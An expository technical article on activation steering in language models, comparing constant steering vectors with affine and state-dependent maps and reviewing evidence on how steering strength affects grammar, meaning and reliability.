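# Constant Steering Vectors and Learned Affine Maps in Language Models

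## Hidden states, steering vectors and affine maps

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights or the prompt. In the simplest form, a researcher adds one fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state at every token. This might make a chatbot more agreeable or quicker to refuse. The method often works and adds almost no computation at run time. Critics object that adding the same vector at every token distorts the text's meaning or breaks its grammar. They have proposed varying the strength from token to token, using a matrix instead of a vector, or computing a new direction from each internal state.

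### What a model holds for each token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement in terms that steering papers still use. Each layer computes something from the token's current list and adds the result back to it, so information stays unless a later layer cancels it. This running sum is the **residual stream**. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's **hidden state**, written $h$ (many papers say "activation"). After the top layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

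In each layer, the attention part copies information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into the current token's, and the feed-forward part then works on each token separately. A change at one token can therefore reach later tokens only through attention.

GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model common in early steering experiments, has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Hidden states in large models can have tens of thousands of numbers. We can picture $h$ as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and steering as moving that point before the next layer receives it.

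### Computing a steering vector

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, though their vectors served a different purpose from today's. They used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 produce one exact sentence when they added it to the hidden states. This worked almost perfectly in the middle of the network (layer 6 or 7 of 12), even when they added the vector only at the first step. It mostly failed at the embedding and failed almost completely just before the output.

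They then took the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the result to the vector of a new sentence could flip its sentiment, for example by changing the description of desserts from "very bland" to "very tasty". In the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) counts this as the first demonstration of steering towards a concept at run time.

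The usual recipe now skips the search and averages hidden states directly. Collect $N_+$ texts that have some property and $N_-$ texts that lack it, run the model on all of them, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The **difference in means** is

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} h_j^{-}$$

and a **constant steering vector** is a fixed $v$ added in the same way at every steered token:

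$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the **steering strength**. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the property.

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) pair each negative example with a positive one and look for the single vector that moves the negative states to their partners with the smallest mean squared error. This vector is the mean of the differences between paired states, for the same reason that the average of a set of points has the smallest mean squared distance to them. They also compared it with other vectors on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts being changed), the mean difference produced the target answer 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a vector taken from a **probe** (a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states) and 68% for the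 direction along which the differences vary most.

This is a good argument for choosing the mean difference over other constant vectors, but it doesn't show whether constant vectors are better than other methods. Im and Li note that the best vector on average may be a poor one for a particular input.

A second justification makes the required assumptions clearer. Suppose that the hidden states with the property and those without it form two round clouds of equal size. More precisely, both are Gaussian with the identity matrix as their **covariance**, the matrix that describes how widely, and in which directions, a set of hidden states spreads around its mean. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) shows that the difference in means is then the direction that most quickly makes a state more typical of the first cloud than of the second, wherever the state is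 in the space. A constant push therefore loses nothing by ignoring the hidden state. If the clouds are stretched or differ in shape, this argument no longer holds.

### Where to add it

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds a steering vector from only two prompts. Its method, Activation Addition, runs the model on a pair such as "Love" and "Hate" and subtracts the second prompt's hidden states from the first's at one layer. It then multiplies the difference by a strength and adds it at the opening positions of the user's prompt. In one test, the pair was "weddings" and a blank. With steering at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

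Turner and colleagues read such results as support for the idea that a model represents a property like love versus hate as a direction, and that this direction stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. The case for a fixed vector depends on the direction being this stable. However, when the two prompts are several tokens long, Activation Addition adds their difference as a short sequence of vectors, one for each position, rather than as a single constant vector. It adds nothing at the positions of tokens the model generates afterwards, so the change affects those tokens only through attention.

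Contrastive Activation Addition does push them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built each vector from a whole dataset of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter that shows its opposite, and the researchers record the hidden state at the letter. Since everything before the letter is identical, the subject of the question should cancel in the subtraction. They then add the averaged difference to every token after the user's prompt. (Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, after the surname that its first author used in the conference version.)

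Papers differ in where they add the vector. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every token position, including the prompt, while *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds one once, at a single layer. The choice matters for any argument about damage, because a vector added only to the prompt changes the context once, whereas a vector added to the output acts again at each new token, and each steered token becomes part of the context for the next. Panickssery and colleagues remark that steering at every position limits how strong the steering can be before the text gets worse, and they suggest trying fewer positions.

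### From a vector to an affine map

Many layers in a neural network multiply their input by a matrix and add a fixed list of numbers, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector amounts to editing the bias. Put that way, there is an obvious next step, which is to edit the matrix as well. An **affine map** replaces the hidden state by

$$h' = Wh + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ an offset. The change that it makes to the state is

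$$h' - h = (W - I)h + b$$

with $I$ the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. If $W = I$, the first term vanishes and only $b$ remains: this is the constant steering vector, with $b = \alpha v$. For any other $W$ the change depends on the hidden state that it acts on, which makes the map a **state-dependent intervention**.

The offset $b$ is worth keeping because zero has no special meaning for a hidden state. Typical states lie far from zero, and a zero component along the "refusal" direction does not mean that a state contains no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, distinguish affine maps from strictly linear ones, which have no $b$ and so always map the zero vector to itself. Some papers still use the linear form. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), for example, compares places to steer by writing the change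 as $Ah$, a matrix times the state. The choice of $W$ and $b$ depends on what the map is meant to do. Under one least-squares criterion, *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives a plain shift between the two means.

The dispute over constant vectors requires sorting steering methods only by what changes from one steered token to the next.

| What varies between tokens | Change to the hidden state | Difference between two tokens afterwards |
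|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\alpha v$ | $h_1 - h_2$ |
| The strength | $\alpha_t v$ | $h_1 - h_2 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)v$ |
| An affine function of the state | $(W - I)h + b$ | $W(h_1 - h_2)$ |
| A nonlinear function of the state | $f(h)$ | $h_1 - h_2 + f(h_1) - f(h_2)$ |

The second row is **token-dependent strength**, where the direction stays fixed but $\alpha$ changes from token to token. The rule for $\alpha$ may use the hidden state or only the token's position, for example by decreasing $\alpha$ after the first ten tokens.

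The rows overlap when the strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, $\alpha_t = a^{\top}h$. Adding the change $v a^{\top} h$ to the hidden state is then an affine map with $W = I + v a^{\top}$ and no offset. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same observation for image generators, about a common, lightweight form of finetuning that adds a matrix of the form $v a^{\top}$ to a model's weights. This in effect adds one fixed direction, with a weight that depends on the input. So a learned matrix in one paper and an adaptive strength in another may be much the same intervention.

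The last column of the table holds the basic trade-off. Take two tokens with hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ and apply the same affine map to both. The offset cancels in the subtraction:

$$h_1' - h_2' = (Wh_1 + b) - (Wh_2 + b) = W(h_1 - h_2)$$

When $W = I$, steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, so the differences between states stay the same regardless of the vector's direction or the size of $\alpha$. With any other $W$, some differences change.

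For example, suppose each state has two numbers, and the second tracks how positive the text is. Let $h_1 = (4, 1)$ and $h_2 = (1, 3)$.

- Adding the constant vector $(0, 5)$ gives $(4, 6)$ and $(1, 8)$. The difference was $(3, -2)$ and still is.
- A matrix that sets the second number to zero, followed by the same offset, gives $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 5)$. The difference is now $(3, 0)$.
- A matrix that halves the second number would leave $(3, -1)$, and one that doubles it $(3, -4)$.

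If the aim is to make both tokens equally positive, the zeroing matrix does it and the constant vector can't. The second token started out more positive and ends up more positive, perhaps by more than anyone wanted. But suppose that the second number also helps the model keep track of whether the subject of the sentence is plural. The constant vector leaves that distinction in place, while the matrix has wiped it out, and no later layer can recover it from these two states. (Shrinking and stretching are milder. The information survives, at a scale that the later layers did not see in training.)

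An affine map with matrix $W$ changes the covariance of a set of hidden states from $\Sigma$ to $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Adding a constant vector is the case $W = I$, so it shifts the mean of the states but leaves their covariance unchanged.

Constant vectors can still do harm. The identity covers only tokens that receive the same added vector. Contrastive Activation Addition does not steer prompt tokens, so every difference between a prompt token and an output token shifts by $\alpha v$. The identity also holds only at the layer of the intervention. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. That computation is nonlinear. For example, most models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it, so after a very large vector is added, the unchanged differences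 make up only a small share of what the next layer receives.

### Measuring success and damage

*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the aim of steering as moving hidden states towards a concept while disturbing unrelated concepts as little as possible. This requires measuring both the movement and the disturbance, and neither is straightforward.

To measure whether steering works, researchers count topic words, run a sentiment classifier on the output, measure the probability of a particular answer letter, or ask a second language model to grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues measured answer-letter probabilities and had GPT-4 grade text on a nominal scale of 1 to 10. The results were uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the corrigibility vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy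 vector slightly lowered that of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. On open-ended questions to the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the refusal vector left the GPT-4 grade unchanged at 4.62.

Averages like these can also hide many **anti-steerable inputs**, inputs for which steering produces the opposite of the intended effect.

Damage comes in two main forms. **Semantic drift** is movement of the text away from the meaning or topic that the prompt calls for. **Syntax degradation** is ungrammatical, broken or repetitive text. The standard instrument for the second is **perplexity**, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens,

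$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

so a value of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

Papers use perplexity in two ways. One is to test how well the steered model still predicts ordinary human text. An earlier version of *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, describes dividing the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's, leaving out the positions where the vector is added. The later version reports that the wedding vector gave a ratio of 0.875 on sentences about weddings and 0.994 on other sentences. Typing "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so the vector harmed prediction of unrelated text less than the word did.

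The other way is to let the steered model write and have a separate model score the result. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an open model from Meta, to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, the success rate rose from 17.5% to 43.2% and perplexity from 8.95 to 24.2. Researchers commonly read such a rise in perplexity as lost fluency, and some of it surely is, but a positive review that turns negative is surprising even when it is well written. Perplexity can also understate lost fluency. One output that Subramani and colleagues print at a higher strength reads "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and a loop like that gets easier to predict with every repetition.

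Turner and colleagues measure semantic drift by the similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and its continuation. In the same film-review test, this similarity fell from 0.430 to 0.387. Again, part of the fall may be the change of tone they intended.

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) avoids judging the text at all. It compares the probabilities $p$ that the unsteered model gives to each possible next token $y$ with the probabilities $q$ that the steered model gives in the same context:

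$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This measure is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. It doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it is most useful on prompts unrelated to the target property, where any change is a side effect.

Finally, general benchmarks test whether a model retains its knowledge under steering, and the results depend heavily on the details of the test. Turner and colleagues found a negligible effect on nearly 30,000 factual sentences, but they used the wedding vector, which their other tests apply at strength 1, and they describe strengths between 3 and 15 as typical. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, cut down to two options per question, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered model gave the right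 option an average probability of 0.63. Under steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they count as no significant effect. However, the drop to 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's lead over guessing.

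## How a constant push can damage text as it is generated

Critics of constant steering vectors usually accept that one fixed vector can make a whole text happier or quicker to refuse. Their complaint is about structure: the vector pushes nouns and verbs in the same direction whatever the context. The argument has four steps:

1. The added vector is the same at every steered token.
2. The change that the text needs differs from token to token.
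3. Errors build up, because each new token draws through attention on earlier steered tokens.
4. In the end, meaning or grammar fails.

Step 1 is true by definition at the layer where the vector is added. Step 2 is plausible. Panickssery and colleagues took the dot product of their steering vectors with the hidden state at each token of ordinary text, and found that it roughly tracked how much of the behaviour the token showed. With the refusal vector, the dot product was positive for "I cannot help" and negative for "hack into your friend's Instagram account". A model halfway through a refusal presumably needs a smaller push toward refusal than one halfway through a hacking guide.

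But a mismatch between the push a token gets and the push it needs matters only if the model then picks a wrong word. Whether it does depends on the size of the push.

### The same offset at every position

To choose the next token, a model gives each token $z$ in its vocabulary a raw score, called a **logit**. The logit is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with a stored list of numbers $u_z$ for that token. The model then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose that we add the steering vector at the last layer, and ignore the rescaling that most models apply just before this step. The new logit is

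$$u_z^{\top}(h + \alpha v) = u_z^{\top}h + \alpha\, u_z^{\top}v$$

Because the second term doesn't contain $h$, steering raises or lowers the logit of "cheese" by the same amount at every position, whether the next word should be a noun or a verb.

Say we want a model to claim that the Moon is made of cheese, and the vector raises only the logit of "cheese". Consider two positions, with three candidate tokens each:

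| Text so far | Logits before steering | "cheese", unsteered | Offset of 2 | Offset of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | "is" 6, "cheese" 1, "the" 0 | 0.7% | 5% | 95% |
| The Moon is made of | "rock" 4, "cheese" 3, "is" 0 | 27% | 73% | over 99% |

With an offset of 2, the constant vector does more or less what we wanted. It raises "cheese" by the same amount at both positions, which is enough to overtake "rock", which leads by 1 at the noun position, but not "is", which leads by 5 at the verb position. Any offset between 1 and 5 has the same effect. Above 5, "cheese" also overtakes "is", and we get "The Moon cheese".

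So in this simple case, a constant push does harm only when it is larger than the margin by which the model scores grammatical words above others. A method that could distinguish the two positions would not have this limit, but that advantage matters only if the constant push must be nearly that strong to work.

If the model samples from its probabilities, the 5% chance of a stray "cheese" at each such verb position adds up to about a 62% chance of at least one in a text with twenty of them. Long sampled texts therefore need a weaker push than short ones, even if an error at one token doesn't affect any other. A model that always picks the most likely token would never make this mistake.

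### What rescaling does to a large push

Most steering happens in the middle of the network, where the model rescales each hidden state before the next layer reads it. Suppose that $h$ has length 10 and we add a push $s$ at right angles to it. The cosine between the old state and the new one, which is all that rescaling preserves, is

$$\cos(h, h+s) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert s\rVert^2}}$$

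This is 0.71 when the push has length 10 and 0.20 when it has length 50.

Now take the hidden states of two different tokens, both of length 10, at right angles to each other and to the push. Their cosine starts at 0. After the same push to both it is

$$\cos(h_1+s,\, h_2+s) = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{100+\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

or 0.50 at push length 10 and 0.96 at 50. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ still has a length of about 14, but if the model rescales both states back to length 10, a push of 50 shrinks it to less than 3. To the next layer all the positions look nearly alike, and it has little left with which to tell a noun position from a verb position.

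Any sufficiently long vector would make grammar fail here, even one that pointed towards good writing. This failure doesn't depend on nouns and verbs needing different directions.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. It describes an art installation in which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, repeatedly taking its own output as input. To keep the text readable, the team built vectors pointing away from broken passages and towards Conrad's prose. They added these vectors while the model continued passages that were already broken, and a second language model judged the results. It judged 83% of the continuations clean without steering, 78% with an added vector 5% as long as a typical hidden state, and 10% with one 50% as long.

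A push half as long as the state and at right angles to it only lowers the cosine between the original and pushed states to 0.89, so the geometry above doesn't explain a collapse that early. One likely reason for the collapse is that hidden states share a large common component, so the differences between tokens are much smaller than the states themselves. A push that is short compared with the whole state can still be much larger than those differences.

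### How an identical push can have different effects

Defenders of constant vectors can reply that step 1 describes what goes into the later layers, and the text depends on what comes out. Those layers are nonlinear. Picture a unit in a feed-forward layer that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. At one token its input is $-5$ and at another it is 1. A push that adds 2 to both leaves the first output at 0 and raises the second from 1 to 3. The unit has turned an identical push into an effect at one token and nothing at the other. (A push that adds 8 switches the unit on at both, so this protection also runs out at high doses.)

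There is some evidence of this in real models. *Deep Noir* (2026) steered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as it classified emails as spam or ordinary mail. Replacing single words of the email with a blank token changed the size of the same vector's effect, which was larger when words like "refinance" and "smtp" were present. On anti-steerable inputs, the context reverses the effect.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports an experiment that limits how far the reply applies. The experiment added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping everything that the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had already turned the push into something specific to the context, the effect should have survived. In all fourteen cases the effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network (from blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model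 and 18–25 in a Llama model). Comparison directions also began to affect the answer well before those blocks, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, for these word-level tasks the vector seems to have mostly passed through the layers unchanged and affected the answer near the end, which makes the last-layer arithmetic a better guide than one might expect.

### How the effect changes with strength

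Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) describe *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* as the first theoretical analysis of the strength $\alpha$. They use a much simplified model in which each context has its own hidden state, a single matrix turns that state into logits, and training has fitted the probabilities in the data perfectly. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of words, and a context contains words from only one concept. They say this last assumption isn't realistic.

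The steering vector is a difference in means. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept minus its average after those that don't. Steering then changes the probability of $z$ after a context $c$ to

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(y)}}$$

This is the "cheese" example again, with an offset of $\alpha M(z)$. Differentiating gives

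$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z \mid c)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z \mid c)\,\bigl(M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha\bigr)$$

where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. That average climbs as $\alpha$ grows. A token gains probability as long as its own $M(z)$ is above the average, and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and fall again, and only those with the very highest $M(z)$ keep rising.

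The peak comes at different strengths in different contexts, so the best strength also varies. This supports step 2, but only for the strength, since the direction stays fixed. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues count this in steering's favour because it keeps the text on the concept. But the tokens outside the concept include the verbs and articles that a sentence needs, and these start to decline first as the strength increases.

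They also prove a result about **cross-entropy**, the logarithm of perplexity. For small $\alpha$ the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \times \text{the average variance of } M(z) \text{ over next tokens}$$

From this they conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. That is true in their model, but it applies to other smooth interventions as well as constant vectors. Their model predicts the data perfectly before steering, so any smooth intervention that changes its probabilities, including an affine map, makes its predictions worse. As with constant vectors, the damage at small strengths is roughly proportional to the square of the strength.

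In the cheese example, neither cross-entropy nor KL divergence can distinguish a false noun from a broken sentence. Let $M$ be 1 for "cheese" and 0 for everything else. The variance is then 0.007 at the verb position and 0.195 at the noun position, so by the formula a small push raises cross-entropy almost thirty times as much at the noun, where we want it to act. At an offset of 8, the KL divergence from the unsteered model is still larger at the noun (4.6 against 3.0), although only the verb position is now ungrammatical.

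Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in real transformers, if every position gets a push and $\alpha$ grows without bound, the rescaling removes everything except the steering vector in the limit. The logits, and therefore the next-token probabilities, then become the same for every prompt.

They then tested eleven language models on twelve concepts. They computed each vector from 500 generated texts that showed the concept and, in the featured experiments, 500 samples from an empty prompt. They added the vector to every prompt position at a middle layer. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around $\alpha = 0$ and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. They also generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a language model judge whether the concept appeared. The share of continuations with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped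 curve as the strength increased.

At some layers and strengths, the most likely next token became a dash or a full stop instead of a word related to the concept, and the text degenerated. The simple theory doesn't predict this, because under it the target concept can only become more likely. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Two nouns and an adjective competing for the same position is roughly what we'd expect once the vector outweighs the grammar of the prompt.

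### Steering the grammar itself

If constant vectors were bad at structure, they should do worst when the target is itself grammatical. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on verb tense (past, present, future) and aspect (whether an action is completed or ongoing, as in "has driven" and "is driving"). They used chat versions of Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). From about 1,500 labelled sentences, they computed one direction for each tense and aspect, using a method similar to the difference in means that also accounts for covariance. They added the direction to the latest token at every step of generation.

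The model was tested on three tasks: writing a sentence with no set content, repeating a given sentence after two examples of repetition, and converting a sentence to another tense or aspect, again after two examples. An output counted as a success if a probe found the new tense in it and the text was not degenerate. Text was degenerate if it was too repetitive or if a part-of-speech tagger (a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on) found no verb.

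When the model could write any sentence, tense steering succeeded 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. Aspect was harder, at 66% and 51%. When the examples in the prompt worked against the steering, success ranged from 18% to 73%. These figures are for the best layer and strength found in a search, so a first attempt may succeed less often. Still, the 94% and 96% success rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction for all tokens can't handle structure.

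The damage was to the meaning of the text. When asked for a random sentence in three slightly different wordings, the unsteered Llama model wrote about a sunset, a sunny sky and a company policy. With the present-tense direction, all three outputs began "I am a 25-year-old". These outputs are grammatical, but the direction introduced its own subject matter, which the definition of success did not penalise. Klerings and colleagues measured the shift with BERTScore, a similarity score based on another model's hidden states. Steered and unsteered outputs scored 0.56 on free sentences, 0.69 on repetition and 0.77 on conversion, so the content changed less when the prompt specified more of it.

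Steering tense often changed aspect too, and vice versa, even though their directions were nearly at right angles. On average, fewer than half of the outputs changed only in the intended property.

A small follow-up is the best evidence for step 2. Llama was told to repeat "It is snowing." while being steered towards the past tense at different places. Adding the vector once, at the token just before the verb, gave "It was snowing." Adding it at the verb had no effect. Adding it to the final token throughout generation gave a different sentence, beginning "It was a day". The comparison covers only two tenses and three sentences per task, and the outputs were judged by eye.

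This also comes closest to testing the claim about nouns and verbs. A proper test would steer every token and compare the errors at noun, verb and other positions with those of the unsteered model. No published study seems to have measured damage by part of speech. Klerings and colleagues use their tagger to catch sentences without a verb and to decide where to steer. They also say there are still few systematic evaluations of steering strength and side effects, citing *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024).

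### Do errors build up?

Step 3 does not distinguish between two ways a steered token can affect later ones. First, attention reads stored data computed from the altered hidden states of earlier tokens (the **attention cache**). Second, the steered words are part of the text that precedes later tokens, and they remain there even if steering is switched off.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of activation steering can amplify across layers and time steps, which makes the method unstable. It proposes editing the attention cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and making no further changes during generation.

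Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the first route directly. The method adds a fixed direction at each paragraph break to discourage a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from endlessly rechecking its reasoning. At full strength, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. Vitenko ran the same text of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Steering changed the probability of the token directly after a steered break by a median factor of 793. Everywhere else, where steering could act only through the cache, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

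That result is clear evidence against build-up through the cache, but only for very sparse steering, since only about 1% of the tokens came right after a steered break. Vitenko suggests this sparsity is one reason the edits don't accumulate, and cites a 2026 paper by Kang and colleagues in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared denser schedules. It raised the strength of a difference-in-means vector until most outputs came out corrupted or incoherent:

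| Steered tokens | Breaking strength, Gemma | Breaking strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The text breaks at the same strength whether every output token is steered or only one, which suggests that damage does not mainly accumulate over the output. These limits are round numbers, probably from a coarse search, so there may be a smaller difference. Steering the whole prompt lowers the limit by a factor of ten or more. A plausible reason is that the model can keep drawing on an intact prompt through attention, however hard the current token is pushed, but has no clean context to use when the whole prompt is steered. Attention to steered tokens therefore does matter, but in these tests the prompt tokens mattered most.

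The result for the last prompt token also seems to conflict with an older finding by Turner and colleagues that adding their vectors at the last position reliably broke the output's syntax. They guessed that adding the vectors there kept the model from working them into its usual attention processing. They used different vectors and older models, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two findings.

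The second route, through the generated text, looks more dangerous. Wei and colleagues gave their unsteered model ten passages of context and asked for the next one. The continuation was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. One degenerate passage makes the next more likely, so a constant vector that causes even one can do lasting harm, even if its direct effect never grows.

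Desired effects can also persist from early tokens to later ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, keeps much of the control gained by steering throughout and does less harm to general abilities. It leaves open whether the push changes some lasting internal state or simply produces opening words whose style the model then continues. Either way, much of the later steering seems to add little control while doing some harm.

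### Three ways for a long text to fail

In step 4, meaning or grammar fails. These are separate failures, and people often confuse them with a third, in which the steering itself fades.

Syntax degradation is the easiest kind of damage to see. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) shows constant steering producing "Since Since Since..." on a complex task. In the *Typhoon* experiments, a judge model labelled every passage in runs of 529 passages. Incoherent language rose most under what Wei and colleagues call static steering, which picks a fixed layer and strength for each passage.

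Semantic drift was common under every method in the same experiments, steered or not. New characters appeared, and scenes moved ashore. Counting all kinds of failure, the judge marked 65% of passages as degenerate under static steering, 50% with no steering and 44% when prompts alone set the tone. Having a small model continue its own output for hundreds of passages is a harsh test, but any study of long texts that omits the unsteered baseline will wrongly attribute many failures to steering.

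In ordinary answers, steering does cause drift. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steered models often ignored the user's request and produced only the target behaviour. Their coherence score was 49.3, compared with about 88 for models given the same instruction in a prompt. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) found subtler, unintended changes in fifteen features of the text. Steered answers were more ambiguous, more contradictory and less formal, and they offered less evidence.

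That study also tried to repair six of the features by adding a second constant vector for each. On samples that steering had driven from one extreme to the other, this worked 78% of the time and kept the intended behaviour 93% of the time. If another constant vector can undo the damage, much of it must come from what the first vector contained, so the fact that the vector is the same at every token can't be the main problem in those cases.

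Standard measures miss part of this damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards and away from various personas. Coherence, as graded by another model, collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering towards an extreme persona than away from it. Perplexity did not fully reflect this difference, and an instruction-following benchmark missed the early breakdowns. Steering can also make answers much longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when steering strongly towards compassion, but not when steering towards honesty.

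If the steering only faded, its effect would weaken but the text would stay sound. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a paper on writing medical reports, argues that a fixed vector is brittle in long outputs because the model's own text drifts away from the examples used to train the vector. The push is then applied to hidden states it was not meant for.

Vitenko's measurements show the opposite pattern. Over 120 questions, mostly school mathematics, the unsteered model opened 41.8% of its 6th to 10th paragraphs with a word of doubt such as "Wait", and 46.8% of its 31st to 50th. With steering at every paragraph break, the figures were 0.4% and 0.0%. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, left them near 40%. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, so the model wasn't simply breaking down. On hard competition problems, however, steering lowered accuracy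 by 3 to 7 percentage points across model sizes, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts when steered at full strength.

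## When one direction does not fit every input

Steering can also fail while the text stays fluent. The steering vector may have no effect, or it may make the model less likely to show the intended behaviour. Reducing the strength helps with broken grammar but not with these failures, because the direction is still wrong.

### How often steering backfires

Early steering papers mostly reported averages over a whole test set. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 sets of two-option questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to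 1.5. A question's **steerability** is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven points, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, partly because of a trivial bias towards particular answers. The wanted answer was A on half of the training questions and B on the other half, so the effect of the letters on the vector should have cancelled out. Yet the vectors often worked better towards one letter, which varied by dataset. Answers of "Yes" and "No" showed a similar bias. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

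The last-layer arithmetic from the cheese example helps to explain a reversal rate near 50%. A constant vector added at the last layer changes the gap between A and B by the same amount on every question. If it favours A, it helps when A is the wanted answer and does equal harm when B is. A vector can favour a behaviour instead of a letter only if later layers combine it with the question's information about A and B. A vector that contained no information about the behaviour would therefore also have a reversal rate of about 50%, so this rate need not mean that the behaviour has two opposite directions.

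Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, which suggests that steering failures come more from the behaviour or the questions than from the particular model. When they changed the system prompt or the user's prompt, vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, but less well. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

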